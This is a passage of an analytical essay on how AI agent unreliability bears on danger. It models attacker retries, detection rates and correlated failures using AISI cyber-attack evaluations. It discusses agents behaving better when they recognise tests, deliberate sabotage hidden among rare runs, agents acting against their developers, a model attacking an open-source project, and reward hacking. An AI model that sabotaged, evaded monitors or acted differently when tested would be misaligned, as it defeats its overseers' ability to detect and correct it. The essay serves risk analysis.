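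The search suggests that incidents this severe were not widespread in the transcripts Anthropic scanned, provided that the scan would have found them. To estimate a rate for ordinary use from such a search, a company would need a random sample of ordinary runs, a fixed definition of harm and a measurement of how many harmful runs its reviewer misses. It could measure the misses by planting known harmful runs among the transcripts. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the company needs twice as many transcripts with no harm found to support the same upper bound on the rate.

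## What the spread between runs implies for how dangerous agents are

Nobody has measured how often agents in ordinary use cause serious harm, so the debate about their danger relies partly on arguments about reliability. Some sceptics argue that agents that break down so often cannot carry out long harmful plans. Others reply that an attacker can try again, and that breakdowns themselves become dangerous once many agents are running.

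### Can an unreliable agent carry out a long plan?

Suppose a harmful plan takes six months (26 weeks) of continuous work, and the agent has a 5% chance each week of collapsing for good. Its chance of finishing is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. For a 90% chance of finishing, the weekly risk of collapse would have to be about 0.4%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real situations. They also argue that organisations will not let a system make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical work. For example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would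 shut it down and redesign it. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) predicted that rare errors would keep AI unsuitable until at least 2029 for settings that demand high assurance.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that agents are unreliable but does not conclude that this makes them safe. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025), he doubts that language models will ever be a sound basis for agents, because a task with many steps offers many chances for error. He adds that these errors sometimes lead to catastrophe.

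Agents have become much more persistent since 2025. GPT-6 Astra has worked on a simulated attack for almost two days without breaking down, although that is still far from six months.

Narayanan and Kapoor's two points also protect against different agents. An agent that keeps collapsing can't complete a long plan, but it won't pass their trials either. An agent that passes months of trials has shown it can work for that long, so the trials must detect bad intentions as well as breakdowns. This is difficult if the agent recognises a test and behaves better in it. The trials also don't restrict attackers, who choose their own agents and don't need an employer's approval.

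Narayanan and Kapoor's wider case does not depend on agents staying unreliable. They treat deception as an engineering problem and rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as better network security and human control over important decisions. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

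A stronger objection to the six-month calculation is that the agent doesn't have to finish in one unbroken run. If someone divides the plan into 26 weekly stages and saves the work after each, a collapse loses only that stage's work. Each stage then takes 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 attempts on average, so the whole plan takes about 27.4 weeks. The agent almost always finishes, on average about ten days late, instead of failing 74% of the time. This works only if somebody notices the collapse, the saved records are correct, and the failed stage did not ruin the rest of the plan or alert anyone to the plan.

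### An attacker needs only one success

AISI tests models on a complete attack against a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

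AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six could be chance (p = 0.37). But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

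1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. At a 60% success rate, the chance is 99%. But ten runs are too few to measure the success rate well. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%, so its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts could be anywhere from 29% to over 99%.

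If an attacker can keep trying, an agent's unreliability mainly increases the number of attempts needed. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 3.3 at 30% and 1.7 at 60%. Even at 1%, the average is only 100 attempts, which may be practical if each one takes few resources and nobody notices the failures.

The same arithmetic applies to attacks on agents. Marcus cites a large study in which attacks succeeded 1.45% of the time against even the most secure system. At that rate, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 48 independent attempts.

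Retrying also requires the attacker to know which attempt worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Resubmission raised the share of questions solved by 9.3 percentage points when models got no feedback, and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was correct. A hacker sees at once whether the agent has taken over a network, but someone who asks for instructions for building a weapon may get ten plausible answers and have no safe way to find the right one.

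### What detection changes

In The Last Ones, agents started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore give an estimate of p but not of how often a real company would catch the attacker.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, defenders catch it with probability d, and otherwise nothing changes and the attacker can try again. Being caught ends the attack. If P is the overall chance of success, then

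P = p + (1 − p − d)P

because an attempt that neither succeeds nor gets caught puts the attacker back at the start. Solving for P gives

P = p/(p + d)

| Success per attempt (p) | Detection per attempt (d) | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 10% | 75% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% |

If 30% of attempts succeed and defenders detect the other 70%, they catch every failure, so the attacker gets only one try. If defenders detect only 10% of attempts, the attacker can retry after undetected failures, which raises the chance of eventual success from 30% to 75%. Most of that gain comes within the first five attempts, which give a 69% chance.

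The overall chance of success depends only on the ratio of p to d. An agent that succeeds in 3% of attempts and gets caught in 1% will also eventually succeed 75% of the time. An unreliable agent is therefore much less dangerous if its failures are conspicuous. A failure like that of the vending agent, which reported its daily fee to the FBI, could alert defenders to a secret attack, while an agent that silently stops working would give them nothing to notice.

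Detecting an attacker at one company also does little to protect the next if the attacker remains free. With p at 30% and d at 70%, each company has a 70% chance of stopping the attack, but an attacker who tries ten companies has a 97% chance of breaking into at least one. Detection limits the total harm only if it leads to an arrest or a blocked account, or if companies warn each other.

An agent acting against its own developer is in a weaker position than an outside attacker, because a developer that catches one copy can stop all the others by withdrawing the model. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and d of being caught, the chance that one copy succeeds before any is caught is at most p/(p + d), however many copies try.

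Retries matter less as agents improve. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's better-defended network in every completed run, so an attacker using an agent this capable may need only one attempt.

### When attempts are not independent

The 83% figure assumes that each attempt has a 30% chance of success, independent of the others. This may be reasonable for repeated attempts on one simulated network that AISI resets each time, but not if the 30% is an average over many networks and failures cluster on some of them. If an agent always succeeds on 30% of networks and never on the rest, the chance of at least one success in five attempts on a randomly chosen network is still only 30%.

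McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, measured something related. They compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total number of tokens. These are averages over six models:

| Test | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
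| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |

On the three tests with tools, ten attempts added at most about six points. Newer models gained less from splitting the tokens across several attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. This suggests that restarting a strong agent works less well than letting it continue.

The comparison does not cleanly test independence, though, because each short attempt had only a tenth of the tokens of a full-length one. A rich attacker could pay for ten full-length attempts. The researchers also left The Last Ones out of this analysis, so it is unclear how much attempts at it would gain or lose.

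On a real network, earlier attempts also affect later ones. Defenders may repair the weakness that the agent first used, which lowers p, or watch more closely, which raises d. The attacker may instead keep a stolen password or learn which route is blocked, which gives later attempts a better chance than the first. Agents can also share such material, as some did in AISI's July test.

### Rare failures among many agents

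If agents fail in 0.1% of runs, 30,000 agents that each complete one run will produce 30 failures on average. The chance that none fails is practically zero, even though any one user would almost certainly see the agent succeed.

A tester would need 2,995 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. On Vending-Bench 2, that many runs with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $311,000. After 299 runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1% at the same confidence level, which would mean 300 failures among the 30,000 agents.

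Some measured rates are far higher. *AI's Reliability Gap*, in Arachne Mag, reports that in the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, GPT-5.5 committed safety violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. The violations included failing to protect personal data and acting without authorisation. If these rates held in ordinary use, such violations would occur on 1,800 of every 30,000 tasks for GPT-5.5 and 3,600 for Claude Opus 4.7, but rates from two sets of test tasks may not carry over to other work.

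A count of failures also leaves out how much damage each one does. Thirty deleted production databases could ruin several companies, yet they would add the same number to the count as thirty wrong soda orders, which are only a nuisance. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that businesses already protect consequential decisions with financial controls and safety rules. On this view, a company can manage its agents' mistakes much as it manages its employees' mistakes, for example by requiring a second approval for large payments.

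This reply is persuasive if failures are independent. If each of 30,000 agents has a separate 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, there will usually be between 19 and 41 failures a day, and a company can plan for that. But suppose all the agents run on the same model, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that a faulty update makes every one of them fail. The average is still 30 failures a day, but there are none on 999 days out of 1,000 and 30,000 on the remaining day, far too many for a staff hired to handle 30.

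### Industrial accidents or wrong goals?

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause accidents rather than consistently pursue a wrong goal, because random variation made up a larger share of errors in longer runs. A plainer account of their work illustrates this with an AI system that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

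Hägele and colleagues give two further reasons. Language models do not pursue goals by nature, so developers have to train them to, and the researchers see no reason why this should be easier than training them to have the right goals. Random errors also build up over a long run unless something corrects them, and correcting them is hard when actions cannot be undone.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception for goals that training rewards by mistake, because more capable models may pursue those goals more consistently. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

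RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the random share of a model's errors is weak evidence about its ability to pursue a harmful goal. A model that makes very few errors may be extremely capable even if nearly all of them are random. A commenter there draws an analogy to Google, which is probably less unified now than when it had fewer than ten employees but is far more powerful.

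One of the researchers replied under RobertM's post, apologising for the hastily written blog post, which the team revised, but defending the main conclusion. The researcher argued that if a model's errors vary between runs, its copies are less likely to pursue the same wrong goal, and so less likely to work together towards it. If a model consistently deceived its developers, the deception would appear as bias in the team's measurements. The researcher also considers measured trends a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

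This reply partly answers the fear that all copies of a model share one hidden aim. But the measure compares separate runs, so it cannot show how purposeful an agent is within a run. Suppose an agent carries out skilful, deliberate sabotage in 1% of its runs and behaves perfectly in the rest. When the result is yes-or-no, the share of error that counts as random equals the share of good runs, so 99% of this agent's error counts as random even though every sabotage was deliberate.

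This measure therefore classes any rare failure as mostly random, whether the agent was confused or followed a plan. The random share also depends on where in the run the tester starts counting. In the replays of its attack on an open-source project, Mythos 5 attacked 83% of the time, which gives a random share of 17%. If only one in ten whole runs reached the point where the replays start, the random share over whole runs would be about 92%, even though the agent's conduct would be the same.

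*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long reasoning can make more answers to a question look plausible than short reasoning can. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, even if the model did not lose track of what it was doing.

The accident inference is therefore a reasonable warning that agents can do harm without having a hidden goal. But it is weak evidence that they will rarely pursue harmful goals, because a deliberate attack in one run out of a hundred would look like an accident in these statistics.

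### Best runs for misuse, worst runs for deployment

Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, taking over the network, in three of its ten runs. That matters more than its average, which AISI reports as 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model. The other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps. An agent that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average but would never take over the network.

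Testers should judge what an attacker could do by the best of many runs, with as many attempts and tokens as a serious attacker could afford. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of token budgets, which shows what is possible both for well-resourced actors and for people with less money. A test of misuse also needs defenders, because pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) leaves out the chance of being caught.

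A company that wants to use an agent needs to know about its worst runs, because even if the best of ten runs goes well, the worst could empty the company's bank account.

A single demonstration is also more useful for judging misuse than for judging deployment. One complete attack proves that the agent can do it, at least in that environment, but one clean run proves almost nothing about rare failures. The website AI as Normal Technology notes that AI companies often publish results on long real-world tasks from a single run. It discusses one by Google, in which agents built an operating system for $916.92. That result shows that the agents can succeed, but a buyer can't tell from it how often they would fail.

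### Would removing collapses make agents safer?

Nobody appears to have tested whether agents cause less harm overall once they stop collapsing. The answer probably depends on who uses them and what else changes.

For ordinary users, fewer collapses should mean fewer lost orders, invented accounts and abandoned tasks. But some agents cause harm while working steadily, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's July test, and fewer collapses would only make them better able to finish what they started.

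How much attackers gain from more reliable agents depends on how often they are caught. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until they succeed or are caught, and removing collapses raises the chance of success per attempt from 30% to 60%. If nobody ever catches the attacker, the overall chance of success is 100% either way, and the attacker only saves time and money. If 10% of attempts end with the attacker being caught, the overall chance rises from 75% to 86%. If defenders catch every failure, it doubles from 30% to 60%. Reliable agents are therefore most valuable to attackers where the defences are good. The gain could be larger still if collapses were what gave the attacker away. If removing them also cut the share of attempts that are caught from 30% to 10%, the overall chance would rise from 50% to 86%.

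Both effects can occur in the same agent. For example, an agent might collapse in 20% of its runs, with one in a hundred of those collapses doing serious damage. In another 0.1% of runs, it might start an unauthorised plan, with a collapse stopping half of these plans because they take a long time.

| | Runs with a damaging collapse | Runs with a completed harmful plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
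| With collapses | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| Without collapses | 0% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Without collapses, the agent causes harm less than half as often. But if a completed plan does more than four times as much damage as a collapse, the total damage increases. If it does ten times as much, for example, the total rises from 0.20 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.70 to 10 × 0.10 = 1.00 units per hundred runs. Removing collapses is clearly an improvement only if developers also reduce the number of harmful plans, or if someone other than the agent can stop those plans.

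If organisations give more access to more reliable agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, an agent that stops collapsing will also get more tasks, larger budgets and probably less supervision. An agent with half the failure rate but ten times as many tasks causes five times as many failures, and each may do more damage because the agent can access more.
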